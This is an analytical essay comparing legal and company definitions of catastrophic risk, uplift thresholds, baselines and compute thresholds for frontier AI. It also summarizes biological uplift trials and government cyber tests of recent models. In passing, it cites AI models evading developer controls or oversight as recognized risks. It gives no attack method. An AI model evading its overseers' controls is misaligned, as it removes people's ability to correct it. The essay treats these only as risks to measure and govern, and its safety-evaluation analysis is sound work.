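| California, Illinois and New York (amended): catastrophic risk | Yes. More than 50 people die in a chemical attack. | No. Each incident kills only three people. | Probably. Intangible property counts, and the model acted alone. | No. It involves neither a listed harm nor a listed route. |
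| New York (original): critical harm | No. Fewer than 100 people are killed or seriously injured. | Probably. Deaths from separate incidents could be added together. | Probably. Theft is a crime of intent, and the loss exceeds $1 billion. | No. There are no casualties or financial losses. |
| EU: systemic risk | Probably. Chemical threats are a specified risk. | Probably. The harm spreads widely through use of the model. | Unclear. One theft may be too contained. | Yes. Harmful manipulation is a specified risk. |
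| OpenAI's governance framework: systemic risk | Yes. More than 50 people die. | Probably, through the EU's meaning and not through the numbers. | Yes. The loss exceeds $1 billion. | Yes, but OpenAI has no working tiers for it. |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm and California's definition of catastrophic risk classify the two poisoning events in opposite ways. The second event kills 50 times as many people as the first, yet California's definition excludes it because the deaths are spread across a thousand incidents. A prosecutor might argue that the release of the model is a "single incident". That seems unlikely to work, because the law refers to an incident in which the model does one of the listed things, and here the model helps a thousand people separately.

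The trade secrets case depends on small details. If human spies had directed the theft, it would fall outside California's definition for the same reason as the gang's attack on the hospital. If the $2 billion were only a fall in the victim's share price, it would not count either. A court might also have to decide whether a company has "lost" files that are still on its servers. I think it has lost property, because a trade secret's value comes from nobody else knowing it, but SB 53 does not settle the question.

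A company may still act on a danger marked "no" in the table. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a model that helps people with basic training create known threats, and it includes no casualty figure. A model that could help with the nerve agent would probably meet that threshold, because the same help could also lead to a much larger attack. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm mainly to decide which kinds of danger to track. It then tests models for abilities rather than estimating deaths. The election case is different because no tracked category covers it.

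### OpenAI's combined definition

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its legal compliance document, uses the harm thresholds from California's SB 53 in its definition of the EU's term "systemic risk". The definition includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", among them the risk of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The phrase "foreseeable and material" also comes from SB 53.

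The sentence does not exactly match California's definition. It covers deaths but not serious injuries, so an attack that blinded 200 people and killed nobody would not reach its casualty figure. It also leaves out California's list of routes to harm, so the gang's attack on the hospital would count.

As written, this doesn't narrow the European meaning. The numbers follow the word "including", so they are examples, not a minimum. OpenAI also says in its introduction that "systemic" covers both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, so the serious injuries still count. Its four risk categories are the four the Code specifies, and its description of harmful manipulation mentions election interference.

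In practice, OpenAI's approach is somewhat narrower than the EU's, though not mainly because of the numbers. The EU's definition does not require harm to be "severe", while OpenAI's does and gives only deaths and financial losses as examples. Those examples would not help an employee decide whether widespread discrimination was severe enough. OpenAI's framework also "currently addresses" only the four specified categories, whereas companies are expected to look beyond them under the Code.

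The treatment of manipulation is a bigger gap. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories and sets out three tiers for each. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand. This is reasonable because the effect of such an operation depends heavily on how many accounts it controls and who sees the posts, and a test of the model alone would measure neither. But it means that OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes election manipulation, even though OpenAI has not defined any test result as too dangerous for release.

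### The definitions in federal bills

Several proposals in Congress start from California's definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft Great American AI Act largely follows it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July, keeps California's numerical thresholds and single-incident requirement. But it changes the first route by adding "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons and replacing "expert-level" assistance with assistance that is not publicly available. The gang's attack on the hospital could therefore count if the model had helped to write the malware.

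The FRONTIER Act also uses the definition differently. It treats a developer's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A small chance of 60 deaths would not rule out a model that was likely to save thousands of lives. The 50-person threshold only determines which harms are included in the comparison.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals from June, also recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50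 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), citing Politico, lists the qualifying causes as a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

If that list is complete, the nerve agent attack would not qualify, because the weapon is chemical. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, while SB 53 requires it to be material. The most important difference is that California's threshold creates duties for the developer, such as assessing the risk and publishing a summary, while the threshold in Anthropic's draft limits the government. Under the draft, the government could not use the bill's power to block a model that posed a smaller or more distant danger.

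In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic defended its proposals as "sensible policies". Within days, the company said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

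### Low numbers and high numbers

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. A team that had to prepare for every way a model might contribute to 50 deaths would have less time for pandemics. This argument works best for setting priorities within a company, where another team can handle harms below the threshold.

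The case for a low threshold is that developers can rarely tell in advance how many people a dangerous ability would kill. A test may show that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, but the death toll would depend on the attacker, the place and the weather. A low threshold also covers smaller attacks that might come before larger ones and serve as a warning. The gap between California's threshold and OpenAI's is even wider for financial harm, and many serious cyberattacks could fall between the two.

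These numbers do not seem to come from a common scale. Dividing the dollar figure by the casualty figure gives about $20 million per person in California, $10 million in New York's original act and roughly $100 million for OpenAI, using the lowest reading of its wording. None of the legislative findings in SB 53 explains why the threshold is 50 people or $1 billion. The law requires a yearly review of the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not of catastrophic risk, so inflation will gradually lower the real value of the dollar threshold.

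Some critics object to setting any numerical threshold. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the complaint that Anthropic's draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. This objection is fairly weak against SB 53, because the law does not make 49 deaths acceptable and its duties add to those in other laws. The objection is stronger against a bill that lets the government step in only above the threshold.

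There is a reasonable argument for limiting the power to block a model, since blocking one hurts its users as well as its developer, and officials could abuse a vague rule. But a lawmaker can require strong evidence of danger without requiring that disaster be imminent. Terrorists might need months to turn a model's advice into a weapon, so on the day of release, when blocking the model would do the most good, the danger could be foreseeable and material but not imminent.

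## Dangerous capability: help to whom, compared with what

Companies test what a model can do and call an ability dangerous when it could lead to severe harm. This definition leaves four things open: whom the model helps, what it helps them do, what they could have done without it, and how sure the company must be. A clear explanation of a laboratory method might help a student a lot but a professor not at all. It might help even the student little if a good textbook explains the method just as well.

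Companies use "uplift" to mean the extra help a model gives someone towards a harmful goal. They measure it against a baseline of the tools and knowledge they assume the person would have without the model. Their wordings look most alike for biological and chemical weapons, so differences there are a fair test of how much the shared term conveys.

### The current wordings

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for known weapons and an upper one for new weapons. Anthropic calls these CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Google DeepMind has "CBRN uplift level 1", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

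| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help is towards | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower (CB-1) | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate STEM degree | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None stated |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
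| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, upper (CB-2) | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or engineering a biological threat from start to finish | None stated |

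The labs' thresholds cover different sets of weapons. Anthropic's 2025 wording included radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current thresholds mention only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological dangers as a research area but has set no threshold for them. Google DeepMind's level covers all four types.

### Novices, graduates and small budgets

OpenAI's novice resembles Anthropic's person with a basic technical background, except that OpenAI requires the background to be relevant. A computer science graduate has a STEM degree and so fits Anthropic's example, but might not count under OpenAI's definition, because programming is hardly a relevant background for laboratory work. If a model could help biology graduates make a known weapon, but not programmers, it would meet OpenAI's High threshold, while Anthropic would have to decide whether helping some graduates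 was enough.

Google DeepMind sorts people by resources instead of education. An unemployed virologist without a laboratory is a low-resourced actor but not a novice. Anthropic's lower threshold could cover a rich group of amateurs, while Google DeepMind's might not.

Other companies add more categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds collects the wordings of six member companies as of that May. Microsoft gave a STEM education as its example of a "medium-skilled" actor, so a chemistry graduate, a novice in OpenAI's terms, would be medium-skilled in Microsoft's. Microsoft's Critical level required a model to significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled actor. Amazon referred to a "non-subject matter expert", which could include a history professor or a surgeon.

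These choices affect test results, because a company testing whether a model helps novices has to recruit some. If one company recruits biology students and another recruits engineers, the same model could produce a large uplift in one trial and almost none in the other, and both companies could accurately report their results as applying to "novices".

### Making a weapon and using it

OpenAI's High threshold covers only the creation of a threat, while Anthropic's lower threshold also covers its deployment. On a literal reading, a model that helped with production and nothing after it would meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

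This difference could matter because models are better at helping with some stages of an attack than others. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which nine specialists in fields such as virology and biosecurity tried to plan a biological attack with the model's help. They found it strongest at the design stage and consistently weaker at the practical stages, where they had to correct it heavily. A model will reach a company's threshold earlier if the threshold is help with any stage than if it is help with the whole sequence.

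The labs also differ on how large an attack must be. OpenAI's High threshold has no minimum size, whereas Anthropic requires serious potential for catastrophe. In its tests of Opus 4.7, Anthropic had its biologists consider events significantly worse than COVID-19 and its chemists consider attacks with more than 3,000 casualties. Both levels are far above California's casualty threshold.

Chemistry also gets less attention than the names of the thresholds suggest. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because the possible harm is greater, and uses their results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports no dedicated chemical red-teaming. The company relied on earlier chemical tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and on a general chemistry evaluation. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts,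 but OpenAI's process could underrate a model that was unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology.

### The year of comparison

The choice of baseline can change the result more than any other part of the wording. Suppose novices score 20 out of 100 on a planning exercise with the tools of 2021, 30 with the best AI models of 2023, and 55 with the best models that rival companies sell today. With a new model, they score 60. That is three times their score with the 2021 tools, twice their score with the 2023 models, and about 9% more than their score with today's rival models.

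OpenAI's baseline is from before ChatGPT, so its measure of uplift includes nearly everything that chatbots have added. In its comparison of cyber thresholds, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists Google DeepMind's baseline as "without generative AI", which should give similar results. California's exclusion for information available without a foundation model is close to this position. Amazon's wording, by contrast, required uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If those tools include rival models, a company could stay below its threshold indefinitely by never being the first to release a dangerous ability.

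The Frontier Model Forum describes the trade-off between a moving baseline and a fixed one, but leaves the choice open. With a moving baseline, each new model may appear to add little risk while models as a whole become much more dangerous. A baseline fixed to a particular year prevents this, but it may become too inflexible as the world changes.

A fixed-year baseline shows how much easier AI has made an attack, which governments need to know when they plan their defences. Today's rival models are a better baseline for a company that wants to know whether withholding its own model would prevent anything. A company can reasonably make both comparisons, but it should not substitute one for the other.

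Anthropic asks both questions, at different stages. Its upper threshold uses 2023 models as the baseline. In its Risk Reports, it may also argue that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If this argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small.

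The baseline for Anthropic's lower threshold has become less clear to outsiders. In the Forum's table, the company compared full access to a model with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The current text of the threshold contains none of this. Anthropic's practice may not have changed much, since it still used 2023 as its point of comparison when it tested Opus 4.7.

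Fixed baselines also become harder to test over time. Evaluators cannot give today's volunteers the internet as it was in 2021, and volunteers who have used chatbots for years may have learned things from them. A comparison with 2021 therefore depends partly on an estimate of what people could have done then.

### The Frontier Model Forum's attempt at consensus

The Forum tried to find what these wordings had in common. Its brief, based on discussions among member companies and outside biosafety experts, describes an "emerging consensus" around a threshold of "non-expert uplift". A model reaches this threshold when it makes people with limited scientific expertise significantly more able to "obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats" than they would be with other available resources.

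The "or" in that phrase makes the consensus version broader than Anthropic's current lower threshold, which joins the stages with "and". But the consensus version is narrower in one respect, because it leaves out chemical weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum finds full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. Every company qualifies the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but these words have no agreed meaning, so developers have to use their own judgement. The Forum says this may make it hard to compare companies consistently. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence but does not know which combination would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

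The Forum also says companies should use the threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards, because an attacker who has the information may still lack a laboratory or dangerous materials.

The brief is therefore better evidence that companies worry about the same scenario than that they would classify a model the same way. It also soon became outdated. Four months later, Google DeepMind changed "a low-resourced actor" to "low to medium resourced actors" and a "mass casualty event" to expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic has since replaced its wording too. In 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the companies' biological thresholds into a common number but found too little evidence to do it.

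### "Significant help" and Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed this threshold. But it acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave such teams significant help by making them more productive in general.

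Anthropic argued that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind. It had meant the threshold to mark a large jump in ability, like the one a team would get from being able to consult one of the world's leading experts at any time. It said it might revise the policy to reflect this.

The revision came on 26 May, two days before the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic printed the old and new wordings side by side in that model's system card. The table also includes the version that applied in 2025, as the Forum recorded it.

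| Date of wording | Whom the model helps | How much it must help | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | "Substantially uplift" their development of weapons, for example by substantially accelerating existing processes | None stated |
| April 2026 (version 3.1) | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | "Significantly help" | Far beyond COVID-19 |
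| May 2026 (version 3.3) | A well-resourced team | Replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new wording is much more precise. In footnotes, Anthropic defines a well-resourced team, puts the number of leading specialists in the hundreds, and sets 2023 as the baseline. The threshold also requires less harm than before, so it is stricter in that respect.

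The new threshold requires more help, though. A model that let an expert team finish two years' work in one would surely give it significant help, but would not meet the threshold unless it could also stand in for a specialist the team lacked. The current wording no longer mentions acceleration, which the 2025 wording gave as an example.

Anthropic calls the change a clarification of what it had always intended, and believes that its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. There is good support for this account. The company described its intended meaning in the Opus 4.7 system card, before it changed the policy, and the specialists who tested that model found that it needed constant steering. Read literally, the old threshold was also close to useless for deciding when a company should do something new, because every useful tool,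 including word processors and search engines, makes weapons teams more productive and would cross it.

But the revision is more than a clarification for future models, because it no longer covers help that speeds up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. Anthropic says it remains uncertain how much of this help Opus 4.8 could give. A separate limit on acceleration would have kept that help covered, although Anthropic would then have needed to say how much acceleration was too much.

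The episode also shows that the policy's published wording did little to constrain Anthropic. The company admitted that a model met the literal text, but it applied the meaning it had intended and then changed the text. It did so openly, and most readers would probably agree with its interpretation. But an outside auditor who had only the policy could have reached the opposite conclusion about Opus 4.7 and been correct under the policy's wording.

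### Uplift trials

Evaluators could use an uplift trial to quantify "significant." They divide the average score of volunteers who had the model by that of a control group who had only ordinary resources. Anthropic treated a ratio of 2 as a signal of concern, and its trials have produced ratios of 1.82 and 1.97.

Both results are below the signal, but 1.97 is below it by only 1.5%. The groups were small, and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, the ranges that show how far chance alone might have moved a result. A result this close cannot show whether the model is above or below the signal. Suppose ten people without the model averaged 30 points and ten with it averaged 59, a ratio of 1.97. If one of the unaided volunteers had scored 10 points lower, the unaided average would have been 29 and the ratio 2.03, which is above the signal.

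Another weakness of the ratio is that, on a test with a maximum score, it depends heavily on how well people do without help. If unaided volunteers average 60 out of 100, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67 even if everyone with the model gets full marks. If the signal is a fixed ratio, a stronger baseline can therefore make it impossible to reach, however capable the model is. Doubling a score may also mean very little or a great deal. Going from 5 points to 10 probably leaves a novice nowhere near success, while going from 45 to 90 could make the difference between failure and success.

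A higher score also does not translate directly into a more likely attack. Anthropic says that practical constraints, including hands-on laboratory knowledge and the difficulty of getting materials, remain hard to quantify, and it is supporting longer studies of some of them. A trial could overstate the danger, because volunteers who do well on a substitute task might fail at the real one. It could also understate the danger, because a determined attacker might spend months with a model, while a volunteer might spend only a few days.

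The trials still have value because they are the only common method that measures uplift directly. They would be far more informative if companies used larger groups, published the ranges and stated in advance what they would do with a result near the threshold. Anthropic has instead relied on other evidence for some recent models, and ran no uplift trials for Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8.

### "Has reached" and "cannot be ruled out"

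In most difficult cases, the evidence doesn't settle whether a model is above or below a capability threshold. The decision then depends on whether a company requires proof that the model is above the threshold or proof that it is below. Even if two companies agree on every test score, one that adds safeguards only when a model "has reached" the threshold will leave them off, while one that adds them unless it can rule out that the model has reached it will put them on.

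Claude Opus 4 was the first prominent case of a model released under stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out the uplift described in its lower threshold, so it released the model under ASL-3, the stronger safeguards it had prepared for models above that threshold. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that the model could help a graduate make a weapon. That August, OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

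Google DeepMind, on the other hand, judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached CBRN uplift level 1. The three verdicts are not evidence that Gemini 3 Pro knew less about biology than the other two models, because Google DeepMind asked about help to different people and used a different measure of harm. It also judged whether its model had reached the threshold, while the other two companies acted because their models might have reached theirs.

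Anthropic now uses precautionary wording routinely. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it said it would "treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", and it later deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same basis, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. The company applies the matching protections by default to new models at the public frontier, so the lower threshold now barely distinguishes one new Claude model from another.

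It is still hard to say whether any of these models has crossed the threshold. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 scored 47% and Mythos Preview 57% on a virology test on which human experts averaged 22%. The specialists who tested Opus 4.7 rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insight that only a world-leading expert could offer). Most gave it a 2, meaning that it could save an expert substantial time. Anthropic regards a median of 2 as a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability, but said it had difficulty determining whether a model had passed the threshold.

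The precautionary approach has an advantage when the safeguards already exist, because guarding a harmless model inconveniences some biologists, who may have to apply for an exemption, while leaving a dangerous one unguarded could contribute to a catastrophe. The approach also saves testing effort. Anthropic says it has put new work into tests for the upper threshold instead of improving those for the lower one.

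However, this approach makes it harder for people outside the company to tell how dangerous a model is. "Treated as CB-1" could describe a model that almost certainly helps novices or one that the company has not examined closely. Governments trying to judge how much the danger has grown would want to know which, but nobody will find out if companies stop measuring once they have applied the safeguards.

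Anthropic requires more evidence before it acts at the upper threshold, CB-2. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, citing weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. It then judged that Opus 4.8 had not crossed it either, largely because Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic checked only with automated tests. Anthropic looked more closely at two evaluations on which Opus 4.8 had done better, and attributed the difference in one of them to a grading script error that had lowered Mythos Preview's score.

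The automated tests are more useful as early warnings than as proof. In one test, models and 57 human specialists had to predict how biological sequences would behave and design better ones. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile of the specialists at prediction but did not reach the 75th at design. Anthropic calls such tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so a good score would not prove that a model could replace a leading specialist.

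Anthropic had a clearer rule for interpreting the specialists' ratings of Opus 4.7. If at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, had rated the model a 4, Anthropic would have taken that as a signal that it might have CB-2 capabilities. No specialist gave it a 4, but two gave it a 3, which meant that using the model was like consulting a knowledgeable expert. Anthropic concluded, with considerable uncertainty, that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons was low.

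Anthropic therefore applies the lower threshold's protections without proof that a model has crossed it, but treats models as below the upper threshold while substantial uncertainty remains. This could be reasonable if the evidence that a model has not reached CB-2 is much stronger, or if the extra safeguards are much more burdensome. But the policy does not specify how confident the company must be at either threshold. A commitment to act if the company sees at least a one in ten chance that a model has crossed the line, for example, would be hard to apply precisely, but outsiders would know how much doubt the company would accept.

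## Threshold: capability, outcome, risk and compute

Thresholds also differ in what they measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four kinds.

| Kind | What sets it off | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The amount of computation used to train a model | The EU AI Act's line at 10^25 operations |
| Capability threshold | Something the model can do | OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, which covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
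| Outcome threshold | A harm the model could bring about | Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a listed threat scenario |
| Risk threshold | The likelihood of a harm of a given severity | Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours |

The last example comes from aviation because Stelling and colleagues found no AI company that had set an acceptable probability for a given severity of harm.

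Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at breaking into hospital networks. The developer can apply a compute threshold by adding up the operations used in training, without knowing anything about hospitals. Testers can apply a capability threshold by having the model attack simulated networks. For an outcome threshold, they must judge whether attackers could use the model to shut down emergency care across a region, and whether the attackers could have done so without it. For a risk threshold, they must also estimate how many groups would try, how often they would succeed and how many patients would die. Moving from compute to risk brings the assessment closer to what the public cares about but makes it much less reliable.

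The Forum says risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society but are hard to use now, so it calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise". They also suit the Forum's members, since a capability threshold does not require them to state how much risk they accept.

### Two thresholds in sequence

Crossing a capability threshold rarely determines by itself whether a company may release a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of its members' policies, describes two stages. A company first checks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if there were no safeguards. If it does, the company applies a separate test, which takes the safeguards into account, to decide whether to release the model or train it further.

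The Forum's February brief and June report use "outcome" differently. In the brief, an outcome threshold is an alternative to a capability threshold, while in the report, "outcome-focused" is another name for the release test, which applies only after a model has crossed a capability threshold. Both can cite Meta as an example because Meta starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes, then rates each model as moderate, high or critical in the setting where Meta plans to deploy it. A company that says it uses outcome thresholds could therefore mean that it starts from harms instead of abilities, or only that it reviews its safeguards before release.

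The release test can also become easier to pass while the capability threshold stays the same. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similar system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Judging a release against other models has the weakness of any moving baseline, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

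### Why laws count operations

Legislatures use compute thresholds mainly because a law has to identify the companies it covers before anyone has tested their models. A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the number without trusting the developer's own safety tests. A company already knows which models it is building but needs a threshold for deciding when to add safeguards, and the number of operations is of little use for that.

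The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is about six times the number of a model's parameters (its learned numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but only about a third of California's.

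The two numbers also have different legal effects. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In California, the number is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer cannot get an exemption by showing that its model is harmless, and officials cannot add a smaller model that concerns them.

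California's SB 53 also has a revenue test. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. If two companies trained equally large and dangerous models, one with $400 million in revenue would have far fewer duties than one above the threshold. The test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it is unrelated to what a model can do.

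A model can therefore cross a legal threshold without crossing any company threshold. A very large model might, for example, be excellent at translation but poor at biology and hacking. The reverse can also happen, because developers keep getting more capability from less compute. If OpenAI trained a small model with 5 × 10^24 operations that could automate attacks on well-defended networks, the model would count as High under the company's framework but fall below the legal thresholds in both California and the EU.

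The Forum says compute is "at best" an initial filter, and these laws mostly use it that way, to determine who has duties rather than whether a model is safe. Missing a dangerous small model is a more serious error than including a harmless large one, which creates some paperwork for its developer. The EU is better placed to correct the more serious error because the Commission can designate such a model.

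Companies sometimes use compute as a filter too. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also accounts for better training methods, or six months of post-training improvements.

### Three approaches to cyberattacks

The companies' cyber thresholds differ more than their biological ones. The table below paraphrases the wording. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

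| Company and level | What the wording covers | What testers must establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, Critical | Developing zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | What the model can do |
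| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | How much more harm to expect than in a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Nothing |

Google DeepMind's wording comes from its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and fits more than one of the Forum's categories. The company describes its levels as capability thresholds, but Anterola and colleagues classify the cyber level as an outcome threshold. "Expected harm" normally means likelihood multiplied by severity, so the level could also count as a risk threshold, though one without numbers.

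A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into hospital networks and one in 100 succeeds, giving 100 break-ins. A new model automates the work, and the criminals double their attempts to 20,000. But hospitals use similar models to repair their software, so only one attempt in 200 succeeds and there are still 100 break-ins a year. The model has removed a bottleneck for attackers, as OpenAI's threshold describes, but it has not increased the expected harm.

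OpenAI's wording is easier to test, but it may trigger safeguards for a model that adds little danger. Google DeepMind's is more closely tied to actual harm, but testing a model alone can't measure how well hospitals will defend themselves. Words such as "sufficient" and "high impact" also leave the company a lot of discretion. Still, Anterola and colleagues think the two levels describe roughly the same harm, so they propose a common minimum for cyber.

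Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for dangers that are significant but not severe. There is one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade oversight, but none for cyber. A model that caused a moderate rise in cybercrime might therefore not reach any of the company's levels.

Anthropic never had a full cyber threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) mentioned sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible source of serious risk, but said that neither the threshold nor the necessary safeguards were clear yet. GovAI notes that cyber operations were under "active assessment" rather than a formal category. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped cyber operations in February 2026 without giving a reason. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come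 to think these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

Oddly, this came eleven days after the Frontier Model Forum, which counts Anthropic as a member, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its first report on applying company frameworks to a single type of risk. Anthropic has revised its main policy four times since then, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has no cyber threshold. The company does cover cyberattacks in the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53.

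### Two models in April 2026

The gap began to matter within weeks. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested it on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

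AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 completed steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. That checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

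These results suggest that Mythos Preview was the stronger model, but ten attempts are too few to show by how much. If two models were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of at least three successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The success at Cooling Tower is further evidence that the newer checkpoint was ahead. But GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, so the two models were at least broadly comparable.

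The companies' policies treated them very differently. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, so its framework required sufficient safeguards before release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes these safeguards as OpenAI's strongest so far. Twelve days later, OpenAI gave the same classification to a faster version of the model. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), this was the first Instant model classed as High for cybersecurity.

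Anthropic's policy, then in version 3.1, had no cyber threshold, yet Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more than OpenAI restricted its own model. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* explains that Anthropic decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. Instead, the company gave a limited set of partners access through a defensive programme, Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software.

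The system card also states that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one commenter said this could mean that the policy had failed to control the release of a dangerous model, or that the model posed a specific danger the policy was not designed to address. Both readings seem right to me, since the policy did not control the release and Anthropic was cautious anyway.

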